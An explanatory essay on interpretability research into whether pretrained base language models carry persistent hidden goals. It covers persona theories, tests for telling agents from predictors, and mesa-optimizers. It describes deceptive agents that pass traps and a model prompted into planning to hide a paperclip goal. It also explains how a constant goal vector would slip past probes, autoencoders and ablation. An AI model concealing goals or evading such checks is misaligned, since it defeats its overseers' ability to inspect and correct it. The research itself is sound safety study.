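# Interpretability searches for persistent goals inside pretrained language models

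## What would it mean for a base model to have a goal of its own?

Large language models are neural networks that generate text. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, until it is good at predicting how each document in an enormous collection continues. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further, mostly on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Well-known products such as ChatGPT and Claude use models that have been through both stages.

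Interpretability researchers, who study what these networks compute internally, have asked whether a base model has any goal of its own. Its output is full of goals because people write about people who want things, but those goals usually belong to a character, meaning a person or agent whose text the model is predicting. A persistent goal would belong to the model itself and steer its output in the same direction whichever character it simulates. Developers don't set out to give a base model such a goal. Whether pretraining produces one anyway is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a model with such a goal could write almost the same stories as a model without it.

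### Predicting people

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. During pretraining, the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss. To write text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

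Many documents are hard to predict without taking into account what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is made by Anthropic, where all three work. In a short story that the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She doesn't know that David has been pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. David's ambition makes the word "lukewarm" likely, whereas grammar alone would not favor it over "glowing".

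That ambition lasts only as long as the text supports it. If the opening says instead that David has happily retired, a warm reference becomes the more likely continuation. If the text starts with the first lines of a bread recipe, no one in it wants a vice-presidency. The weights are the same in all three cases, and only the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, is different. The Assistant works the same way in a base model. If the prompt contains a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the model will continue it, but Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes that performance, before post-training, as pure roleplay.

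In Andreas's account of how training text is produced, an agent with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then produces an utterance. The corpus contains only the utterances, from a huge number of agents who disagree with one another. He claims that models trained on this corpus sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that those representations then influence what the models write.

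Andreas demonstrates both with a toy experiment. An encyclopaedia has three kinds of author: A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas sampled 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network only to predict them. Of the articles the network generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-author, 33 per cent with a B-author and 36 per cent only with an O-author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time.

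This network represents authors, and that representation controls what it writes. But it would be odd to say that the network as a whole has an opinion about its little world, since its articles contradict one another. Andreas says that in real models that learn from people with incompatible beliefs, too, beliefs exist only for the individual agents the model is representing in context.

Evidence from larger models is rougher. Andreas cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a generic prompt, GPT-3, a base model, answered roughly 38 per cent truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20, though neither prompt contained any facts about the test questions. The same weights can therefore produce the answers of an honest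 informant or a crank, depending on the prompt. But 42 per cent of the answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt, so the model's inference of goals from text is partial at best. Andreas's prose examples about people's beliefs and motives are weaker evidence here, because they come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

### Three hypotheses

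The most deflationary hypothesis is that a base model is a predictor with no goals. On this view, it has learned many regularities in which words follow which, and David's lukewarm reference comes from regularities in stories about office rivals. Nothing inside the network corresponds to David's wanting the job.

A richer hypothesis is that the network internally represents the goals of many characters, all drawn from the text it is processing. When the text is about David, a representation of his ambition makes some continuations more likely than others. When the text moves on, that representation becomes inactive or is replaced by a representation of another character's goal.

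The persistent-goal hypothesis includes all of that and adds an objective that stays the same when the characters change, and which the model seldom or never expresses. A researcher who finds David's ambition inside a network has shown that the network represents characters' goals. This refutes the deflationary picture for that case, but makes a persistent goal no more or less likely than it already was under the characters-only picture.

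Actual proposals vary more than this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives an open-ended list of nine things a capable language model could turn out to be internally. Two of them, a loose collection of heuristics and a generative model of token transitions, need no goals. Two more, a simulator with a repertoire of humans and a predictive model of the world, fit the characters-only hypothesis. Four are agents with aims of their own: one pursues a proxy for prediction, such as producing grammatical sentences, one minimises its loss, one maximises its long-run predictive accuracy, and one deceives its developers to gain power. The ninth, a "general inductor", weighs every process that might be generating its data and needs no goal beyond the next prediction.

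Hubinger and colleagues think that larger models, at least, are more likely to be predictive models of the world than simulators of one author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that captured only the author would lack information it needs to predict the text. The characters-only hypothesis should therefore include the setting, so that the network represents David, his office, and the fact that Linda does not know about his plans.

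Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring the preferred states about. By that standard, a model that cared about its accuracy over a whole document would have a goal. It might turn a story into a repetitive chant, because chants are easy to predict. An ordinary predictor would not qualify, because it is what Hubinger and colleagues call myopic. It makes each output the best guess for that position and does nothing to make later guesses easier. Under a looser definition, every base model already has a persistent goal, which is to predict text. Marks and colleagues also warn that no well-established definition of agency exists, and the borderline is blurry in practice.

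The training procedure also doesn't determine which of these a developer gets. Evan Hubinger said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that the loss function people train a model on is distinct from the objective the model learns to follow internally.

### Simulators, operating systems and shoggoths

Most writers on the subject hold some version of the characters-only hypothesis. Its best-known statement is *Simulators*, an essay the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Janus simulators*, the essay's main claim is that models like GPT fit none of the types of AI that theorists debated in the 2010s. Janus sees the model as a simulator and the agents as the things it simulates. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) restates the view for philosophers, describing a pretrained model as an engine for generating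 characters that suit the context, perhaps a knowledgeable physician on one prompt and a Shakespearean villain on another. *On the functional self of LLMs* adds that a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people or processes it can simulate, and that post-training introduces a consistent persona.

Marks and colleagues start from the same picture, ask how far it still holds for finished AI assistants, and lay out a range of views. At one end is the "operating system" view, which treats the model as a neutral simulation engine with no agency. The Assistant pursues goals inside the simulation, but the engine no more puppets it than the laws of physics puppet people. At the other end is the "shoggoth", a tentacled monster that has become the standard cartoon of an alien mind behind a friendly mask. On this view the model has its own inscrutable goals and playacts the Assistant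 to serve them. They compare it to an actor who keeps Hamlet recognisable but has him argue for higher actors' pay, which serves the actor's interest rather than Hamlet's.

The "router", a fairly crude mechanism that picks which character to enact, lies between these. Suppose a company trains its assistant to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch characters whenever the user seems bored, and the system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted to. Marks and colleagues also consider goals one step removed from the Assistant, such as those of a second character who is playing the Assistant, or the direction of a plot in which a helpful AI slowly goes bad. In a base model, these goals would still depend on the text. An implied author comes and goes with the text, as David does, and its goal would be a candidate for a persistent one only if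 the model attributed the recipe, the office story and everything else to the same author.

Nearly all of that discussion, and most of the evidence they weigh, concerns post-trained models. The exceptions are a few comparisons, such as a coin-flip test they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model. They are unsure which view is right for assistants, and they say less about base models. They note that people typically take a base model to predict probable continuations without any agency. In a footnote, they set aside as "especially extreme" the strong form of the persistent-goal hypothesis, in which even a pretrained model is an agent operating a predictor for its own ends, but they don't argue against it. That is reasonable in an essay about assistants, but it leaves the hypothesis unexamined for base models, where it would matter most because developers build every assistant on top of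 one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to taking the other side. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI trained only to predict human text. They compare it to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar without getting drunk herself. Being drunk would make her predictions worse. They conclude that what produces the model's human-sounding text is "something unknown" and not very human-like.

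The argument works well against the idea that a model which predicts angry people must itself be angry, but it does much less to show that the model wants anything. An actress has wishes of her own before she plays a drunk, whereas a base model starts as random numbers and acquires everything it has from the prediction task. The "something unknown" could be a goal, or it could be a large set of mechanisms for predicting what drunk people say. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up with strange preferences, but they argue for that elsewhere. Whether there is reason to expect pretraining to produce a goal is a separate question from whether anyone has found one.

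### Why the output may not settle it

Open talk of a secret goal is weak evidence that a model has one, which limits the obvious test of reading what the model writes. Marks and colleagues started the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model, with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to hide its interest in making paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example of a runaway AI's goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have instilled that one. More likely, the model was completing the sentence with what a fictional AI would say. A base model can do this too, because it was trained on the same fiction.

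In *Agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors*, Hubinger distinguishes a model that has a hidden goal from one that predicts what an AI with a hidden goal would write. Their outputs may agree, but in principle they respond differently to information. If both became convinced that most AIs of their kind end up valuing a certain thing, the predictor should start writing as an AI that values it, while the agent would keep its original goal. Hubinger concedes that this particular case can't serve as a test, because nobody knows how to measure directly whether a deceptive model has a given goal.

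If a model never expresses a goal, that doesn't settle whether it has one. Hubinger and colleagues describe three mechanisms that would all look right on any training input. The model might have the aim of predicting built directly into its weights. It might have only a pointer to that aim, and use its knowledge of the world to work out what the aim involves. Or it might have an unrelated goal and predict well because doing so serves that goal for now. All three could reach the same low loss, so a low loss doesn't show which one a model has.

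A goal can escape notice without any scheming if it rarely affects the model's output. Suppose it affects one prompt in a million, and a team reads the model's output on 100,000 random prompts. The chance that they see no trace of it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 90 per cent. A goal that affects every output slightly is hard to detect when nobody knows the true probabilities. A bias towards A-authors would be easy to spot in Andreas's encyclopaedia, because he wrote the true proportions himself. But nobody knows the true probability that David's reference is lukewarm, so nobody can tell from the stories that a model makes such references two per cent too common, let alone that it does so for a purpose.

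### Tools for looking inside

Researchers therefore look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. These change with each prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Each layer produces a long list of activations for each token. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so a "direction" is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

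A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations, such as Andreas's classifier for author type. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Training a probe also requires examples that differ in the property, such as A-articles and B-articles, and a goal present on every prompt provides no such contrast within a single model.

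To train a probe, researchers must first decide what to look for. They can avoid this by using a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. By reading the texts on which a feature is active, people can often match it to a concept such as sarcasm or secrecy.

The other two tools interfere with the network. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and watch how the output changes. If adding a supposed "ambition" direction makes characters scheme for promotion, the direction has some causal influence on ambition in the text, but this doesn't show whether the ambition belongs to the model or only to the characters.

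Ablation removes a direction or a component to see what the model loses. One part of a network often has several functions, so a change in the output may just reflect general damage. Careful experimenters therefore also remove other parts of similar size for comparison.

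## How would a hidden goal look different inside from a character's goal?

Probes, features, steering and ablation are of little use for finding a goal unless researchers know what one would look like inside a network. Researchers who hope to detect objectives directly have offered a working definition of an internal objective as the criterion that a system's internal machinery uses to select actions that lead to a target outcome. In a chess engine, that criterion is the evaluation function, which scores positions to guide the search for a move. In a thermostat, it is just the stored target temperature. A language model's actions are its next tokens, so its objective would be whatever makes it favor some tokens over others because of the outcome they lead to.

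The same researchers tested the idea on small image-processing networks, not language models, that move a mouse through a maze. They compared a network that had learned to find cheese, one that had learned to head for the top-right corner, and one with random weights, and trained probes to read the cheese's location from each. In the middle and later layers, where they expected the network to choose its move, the probes did best on the cheese-seeker. When the researchers placed a red gem in the maze as an alternative target, probes for its location did about as well on the cheese-seeker as on the random network. So an objective can leave a trace, but the probes also found the mouse's own position, which the network needs for choosing a path but which isn't a goal. The researchers concede that their criteria can't yet tell an objective from other information the network uses to pick a move.

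### Does a goal have to be represented?

Some philosophers would say that looking inside the model is the wrong place to start. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that any system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works on a chess computer, which we can predict won't take a knight by assuming it wants to keep its rook, and in a modest way on a thermostat. Dennett also warns against picturing desires as sentences stored in the head. He thinks desires put into words are special cases, though people express them so often that the picture seems obvious.

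Others also define desire by behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which people want something when they are inclined to do what would probably achieve it if their beliefs were true. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* has a more demanding test, in which the system has to keep turning back towards its target whatever gets in the way. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk as if it did.

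By these standards, a base model as a whole is a poor candidate for having desires. David's ambition for the vice-presidency helps predict his story but not the bread recipe. *Where is the Mind?* notes that Goldstein and Lederman, who also attribute desires by predictive success, find that beliefs and desires don't adequately predict what a model does across all its conversations, though they do help within a single one. A persistent goal that tilted every story by two per cent would barely improve predictions, so on this view we would have little reason to attribute it to the model.

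Representationalists ask for more, namely an internal state that has the right content and functions as a desire. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, a co-author of *Where is the Mind?*, is a representationalist, unlike Dennett, but he doesn't think that representing a goal is enough either. Lecture slides in Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain his reasons with the case of Radioman, who has a mental state that makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin concludes that a desire must also play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a creature's desires fit together.

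In an abstract listed on PhilPeople, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. This counts against base models being agents, because pretraining resembles supervised learning in that the text supplies the correct next token at every position. But according to the Sorbonne Université slides, he treats a chatbot without further training as a borderline case and thinks it is an open empirical question whether next-token training produces practical reasoning as a by-product.

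Butlin's standard is too high for finding persistent goals. If a base model had something like Radioman's compulsion, and every story it wrote drifted towards somebody turning on a radio, that would be a persistent goal whether or not it counted as a desire, and a developer would want to know about it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the usual methods of matching features and circuits to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should be grounded in behavior. They are right that labeling a direction "wants power" is useful only if it helps predict what the model does. But two mechanisms can produce the same text on every prompt anyone has tried and different text on a new one, and people are usually worried about the new one. Researchers therefore need a list of signatures that connect a model's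 internals to its output.

### Separating the model's share from the character's

Suppose a base model continues three stories in which a mayor can afford either a library or a car park. One mayor is a retired teacher, one is a clerk with no known opinions, and one is a motorist who campaigned for more parking. Suppose also that the characters' own preferences give log-odds of choosing the library of 2 for the teacher, 0 for the clerk and −2 for the motorist. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the library, so zero means an even chance and a positive value means the library is more likely. The model then writes that the teacher chooses the library 88 per cent of the time, the clerk 50 per cent and the motorist 12 per cent.

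Now give the model a hidden goal that adds 0.5 to the log-odds whoever the mayor is. For a character c,

L(c) = u(c) + g

where L(c) is the log-odds in the model's output, u(c) is the part that comes from the character and g is the part that comes from the model. The three values become 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so the library's chances rise to 92, 62 and 18 per cent. The same push moves the clerk by 12 percentage points and the teacher by only 4, which is a good reason to compare characters in log-odds and not in percentages.

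A persistent goal differs from a character's goal because g does not depend on the character c, so it ranks outcomes the same way under every character. The model's output can still vary. The motorist still builds the car park four times out of five, and a researcher who only checked which option each mayor preferred would see nothing odd. The constant ranking would have to appear in some internal quantity that rates the library above the car park in all three stories. For a character's goal, the ratings should change with the character. *Where is the Mind?* describes a direction in a post-trained model that tracks the likes and dislikes of whichever character is active.

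A ranking that stays constant across stories is weak evidence of a hidden goal by itself, because people share many preferences. Nearly every fictional character would rather eat than starve, so a network that accurately represented each character's preferences would rank food above starvation in almost every story, even if it had no such preference of its own.

The next signature is an effect that remains after accounting for the characters' preferences. In the example this effect is 0.5, which is easy to see because u(c) is given. In a real model a researcher can measure only L(c). Three characters give three measurements but four unknowns, three values of u and one of g. The measurements 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5 fit a goal of 0.5 with mayors at 2, 0 and −2, but they fit equally well if there is no goal and each mayor likes libraries 0.5 more. Adding a fourth mayor doesn't help, because each new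 character adds one measurement and one unknown. The researcher therefore has to estimate u from another source, such as a large sample of human-written stories about similar mayors, with an error well below 0.5.

Beliefs complicate the subtraction. The teacher will choose the car park if she thinks the library's foundations are rotten, and that choice doesn't reflect what she or the model wants. *Where is the Mind?* cites evidence that a direction for whether a claim is true can also depend on the character, so the three mayors may not share a view of the facts. The stories need to specify what each mayor believes about both buildings.

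Whatever produces the leftover must also help cause the choice. If a researcher ablates the component that carries g, the library's chances should fall from 92, 62 and 18 per cent back to 88, 50 and 12. Steering is less informative, because a "library" direction could sway all three mayors even if the model had never been using it. A harder test is retargeting, in which the researcher edits the suspected goal to favor car parks and checks that all three mayors become more likely to choose them.

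Causal evidence matters more here than in ordinary work on preferences, because a test that identifies ordinary preferences could miss a persistent goal. A probe that predicts which tasks a model likes may only be detecting a description of the task. If a model prefers mathematics, a probe for "this is mathematics" will predict its choices very well. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a project that Butlin supervised, sensibly separates the two by changing the context so that the model's preferences change. A descriptive probe should then stop predicting the choices, while one that has found a real evaluation should still predict them. But a persistent goal wouldn't change with the context. A direction that kept rating the library higher for the motorist would fail this test and look like a mere description, although it might be exactly what the search is for. To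 settle the matter, someone has to intervene on the direction and see whether the choices change.

Even a leftover that affects the model's output might be a habit rather than a goal. The model may favor whichever option the story mentions first, or it may have seen the phrase "build a library" more often. Swapping the order and rewording the options would catch the simplest habits. A better check, using the idea behind the blender, is to have the council veto the library and see whether the story turns to another way of getting one, such as a rich widow's bequest, more often than expected for that mayor. A goal would give us reason to expect this, but a habit tied to particular words would not.

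### Telling an agent from a predictor

All of this still leaves a rival explanation with no hidden goal in it. Suppose that the people who wrote the training text happen to like libraries, and that in stories of this kind the library wins 62 per cent of the time. A good predictor starts from that base rate, which is 0.5 in log-odds, and updates it on what the story says about the mayor. By Bayes' rule, evidence adds to log-odds, so

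predicted log-odds = base rate in the population + evidence about this character.

If the descriptions of the teacher, clerk and motorist are worth 2, 0 and −2, the predictions are 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The hidden goal produced the same numbers, so sampling from the three stories can't distinguish the two explanations, however many samples are taken. Looking for a shared component inside the network won't distinguish them either, because the predictor also has one, which represents a fact about the writers.

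If the 0.5 comes from the base rate, it should go away when the model learns that these particular writers have no such leaning, but there is no reason to expect this if it comes from a goal. Indifference to evidence about what the simulated population wants is the last signature on the list, and it corresponds to the test that Hubinger calls sensitivity to distributional information. The table gives the clerk's chance of choosing the library when the text opens with a convincing description of the writers it comes from. For the hidden goal, it assumes that the training population was evenly split.

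| Described rate at which these writers choose the library | Model with a hidden goal | Predictor with no goal |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 38% | 50% | 38% |

In the last row, the output of the model with a hidden goal also changes, because the model is still predicting the writers and the goal is added to that prediction. Searches should therefore look for a gap between the description and the output that stays at 0.5 as the description changes, rather than for a model that ignores the description.

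Hubinger saw a related problem in his own version of the test, which tells an assistant what most helpful AIs do. A model that predicts what helpful AIs would write should shift its answers more than a model that is trying to be helpful. But the second model should shift too, because what other helpful agents do is evidence about what helps. He therefore thinks the test is better at ranking models by how much they resemble agents than at classifying any one of them.

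He adds that the test works only if the model treats the information as true. Suppose the predictor gives the description half its weight and keeps half of its old base rate. If the description gives an even split of writers, the predictor would put the clerk at log-odds of 0.25, or 56 per cent, and the leftover would look like a hidden goal of half the size. Varying the description helps detect this. If the output moves by only half a unit of log-odds for every unit of change in the description, the model is giving the description less than full weight, and part of the leftover may be the old base rate. If the output moves by a full unit, the old base rate has dropped out, and any remaining gap needs another explanation. This assumes the two sources combine additively in log-odds, which may not be true of a real network.

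Hubinger also describes a version that people can run on existing models, and credits it to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez. The experimenter fills a prompt with examples of the model acting badly. An agent that wants to act well should still act well, whereas a predictor should infer that the text is about a bad agent and continue the bad behavior. If a base model continued the bad behavior, that would not rule out a small persistent goal, because one would expect the output to follow the character with or without one. It would be more interesting if the model consistently behaved slightly less badly than the examples.

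His second test, distributional aggregation, relies on the fact that a predictor averages over a whole population, whereas an agent is one member of it. If a trap gives a deceptive AI what looks like a safe chance to show its true aims, and 99 per cent of deceptive AIs would see through it, a single deceptive agent will most likely behave well every time. A model predicting what a deceptive AI would do ought to give some weight to the one per cent that fall for the trap. If it acts like them in one per cent of samples, the chance of seeing this at least once in 500 fresh samples is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The test misleads in the one case in a hundred where the agent would fall for the trap, and it would also give the wrong result for an agent that occasionally acted at random.

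The mayors can serve the same purpose. Suppose the clerk chooses for five towns in a row. If a hidden goal influences each decision separately, giving a library a 62 per cent chance each time, he picks five libraries in about 9 per cent of stories (0.62⁵). If the 62 per cent instead reflects a divided population, in which 62 per cent of writers always have the clerk choose libraries and the rest never do, he picks five libraries in 62 per cent of stories. Andreas's encyclopaedia network behaved in roughly this way when it produced articles by one kind of author or another. But if every writer leans slightly towards libraries, the result is also about 9 per cent, and only changing the description would distinguish that population from a hidden goal.

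Both of Hubinger's tests use only the model's output, which is a point in favor of Friedman and Duede. Internal evidence is useful when the model doesn't treat a description as true, or when imitating a predictor would serve the model's goal. In those cases, researchers would want to check whether the shared component inside the network changes with the description. It should change if it encodes a base rate, but not if it encodes a goal.

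### A goal that never varies

Most interpretability methods find things by comparing prompts on which they differ. Write the activations on a prompt x as

h(x) = v(x) + k

where v(x) varies from prompt to prompt and k is the same list of numbers every time. If a persistent goal sits in k, the standard tools will tend to miss it for reasons that are simple arithmetic.

A probe learns from the covariance between activations and a label, which measures how they vary together. Because k is constant, Cov(h, y) = Cov(v, y) for every label y. Many experimenters remove the constant even earlier. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which used both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-3-27B, standardised the activations to a mean of zero before passing them to the probes. Its main measure of success was the Pearson correlation, which doesn't change if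 every score goes up by the same amount. These are normal choices for a study of which tasks a model prefers, but they would erase the evidence of a hidden goal in the mayors' scores. The scores 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5 have a mean of 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 2, 0 and −2, which are the characters' own preferences without the hidden goal.

Subtracting one condition from another has the same effect. Researchers often find a direction by subtracting the average activations on, say, generous characters from the average on selfish ones. Since k is in both averages, it cancels.

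Sparse autoencoders lose the constant in a different place. A typical one rewrites the activations as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where the d's are the dictionary directions, the a's say how active each feature is, and b is a bias term, a fixed vector that the autoencoder adds every time. Training penalises or limits the number of active features, but b costs nothing. An autoencoder that gave k a feature of its own would have to pay for it on every token, so the cheap solution is to put k in b. Researchers then read through the features, and few of them would think of asking what the bias term means. If they did, they would find any goal mixed up with everything else that all text has in common.

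Ablation can fail as well. Experimenters often replace a component with its average value instead of zero, to avoid pushing the network into a state it never normally reaches. If the component is constant, its average equals its value, so the replacement changes nothing. Setting it to zero would remove the goal, but also anything else there that later layers depend on, and the resulting damage might be hard to tell from the loss of a goal.

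A constant vector in a model's activations is easier to detect when there is an earlier model to compare with. *Where is the Mind?* points out that fine-tuning can in effect add such a vector, and that if it lies along an existing direction for a character trait, this is equivalent to steering the model on every prompt. Running the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracting the activations would reveal the vector. The only earlier versions of a base model are its random initial weights and partly trained checkpoints, and a direction may not mean the same thing in those.

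However, a vector that is identical on every prompt can't make the model favor the library over the car park until a later part of the network combines it with information about the two options. The resulting ratings differ between options even if the vector is constant, so a researcher can look for them by varying the options as well as the characters. If the ratings come from a hidden goal, they should change with the building but not with the mayor.

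The standard might not be in the activations. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses a remark that Dennett heard from a programmer about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." No part of the program stated this explicitly. Cummins imagines a program that considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring rewards aggression because the programmer had the later stages of the game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program keeps rejecting moves by other pieces and turns to the queen, though it has no goal about queens in memory.

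Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A chess program can hold the current position in memory and reason from it, while the rules that make it play as it does are built in, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. He concludes that such a program doesn't believe it should bring its queen out, though the structure that makes it run contains information to that effect. He also describes a case in which the program lacks even that information. Good opponents regularly force the queen out, and the apparent goal comes from the way they play.

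In a language model, the counterpart of the built-in rule is the weights. Training might shape them so that the model scores some continuations higher, without any activation representing the outcome those continuations lead to. The maze networks suggest that such a goal could be hard to find. The cheese is in a different place in each maze, so the cheese-seeking network has to compute its location, and a probe can learn to read it. The top-right corner is always in the same place, and the researchers said it wasn't clear how the corner-seeking network represents "top-right", if at all. They expected to need different methods to find out. The place to look for a goal of that sort is wherever the network compares options, if it does compare them and doesn't just produce the next word.

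## Do language models search internally, and for what?

A network that compares options needs a criterion for comparing them, and that criterion could be a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) quotes this definition. An optimizer that training produces inside a network is called a mesa-optimizer.

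The chess engine described earlier meets this definition, but the thermostat doesn't, because it never compares alternatives. NicholasKees and janus add that narrowing down possibilities isn't enough. An image classifier reduces an enormous range of possible pictures to a single label, but this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that worries people.

The definition of an optimizer doesn't require the objective to be the same on every prompt. A model could search for a rhyme in one text and a checkmate in the next, and it would count as an optimizer both times without having a persistent goal. Researchers therefore need to find out whether base models search at all and, if they do, where the objective comes from.

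### Would a transformer learn to search?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which a stack of layers processes every token and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The main reason to expect search in a transformer is that search is compact. A program that looks up chess openings has to store the whole book of openings, but a much shorter program might find the same moves by working out their consequences. Training may favor the shorter program.

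But the shorter program takes more work to run, and a transformer can do only a fixed amount of work before it has to produce a token. Information only moves up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models in the rhyme experiments described below, has 80 layers. A search that needs a thousand sequential steps won't fit. The model could get further by writing its intermediate steps into the text, where anyone could read them.

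A transformer's layers don't share weights, either. A chess program defines its evaluation function once and can call it repeatedly. If a transformer evaluates one option in layer 20 and then, depending on the result, another in layer 30, it must have learned the evaluation twice. This duplication cancels some of the savings in parameters that made search attractive.

NicholasKees and janus think these limits rule out many algorithms that list solutions and score them one by one. People seldom search that way. Almost wherever they are going, someone planning a long trip knows early on that they will have to book a flight and get to the airport. A chess player looks for threats, because any good move has to deal with them. Searching over constraints like these eliminates many solutions at once, but it makes the search harder to recognise from outside. A researcher who looks for candidate moves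 inside a chess-playing network won't find them if the network is comparing threats.

NicholasKees and janus argue that a search procedure that works on many different problems can't have a single target built in, so it has to receive the target as an input. A base model has to deal with a wide range of problems, from bread recipes to office rivalries. If pretraining produces a general search procedure, one would expect the text to supply its target. They also leave open the possibility that transformers don't search at all and instead rely on "a giant bag of heuristics".

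### Networks that play games

Games are a good place to look for search because researchers know what counts as winning and, in a puzzle, which moves lead to it. Leela Chess Zero is a very strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer, but not a language model. It takes in a board, with one input position per square instead of one per token, and gives a probability for every legal move.

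Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each has a winning line of at least three moves, starting with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. To test whether Leela uses information about the third move when choosing the first, they used activation patching, replacing some of its activations on each puzzle with those from a run on a slightly altered board. The alteration, such as an extra piece, changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.

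In layer 10, patching the third move's destination square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Leaving out the altered square and the destinations of Leela's first and third moves, the largest effect from patching any one of the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. A probe identified the third move's destination 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

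They also found that one attention head often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but it does not show that Leela meets the 2019 definition. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

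Work on Sokoban comes closer to showing internal search. In this game, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a marked square. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). For each square, probes could predict from the network's activations whether it was going to push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves.

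Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. When the route was for a box, the network took the long one in 56 to 81 per cent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32 per cent when random directions of similar size were added. When the route was for the player, it took the long one in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, compared with 28 to 34 per cent with random directions. The researchers also show cases where the network seems to plan a direct route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one.

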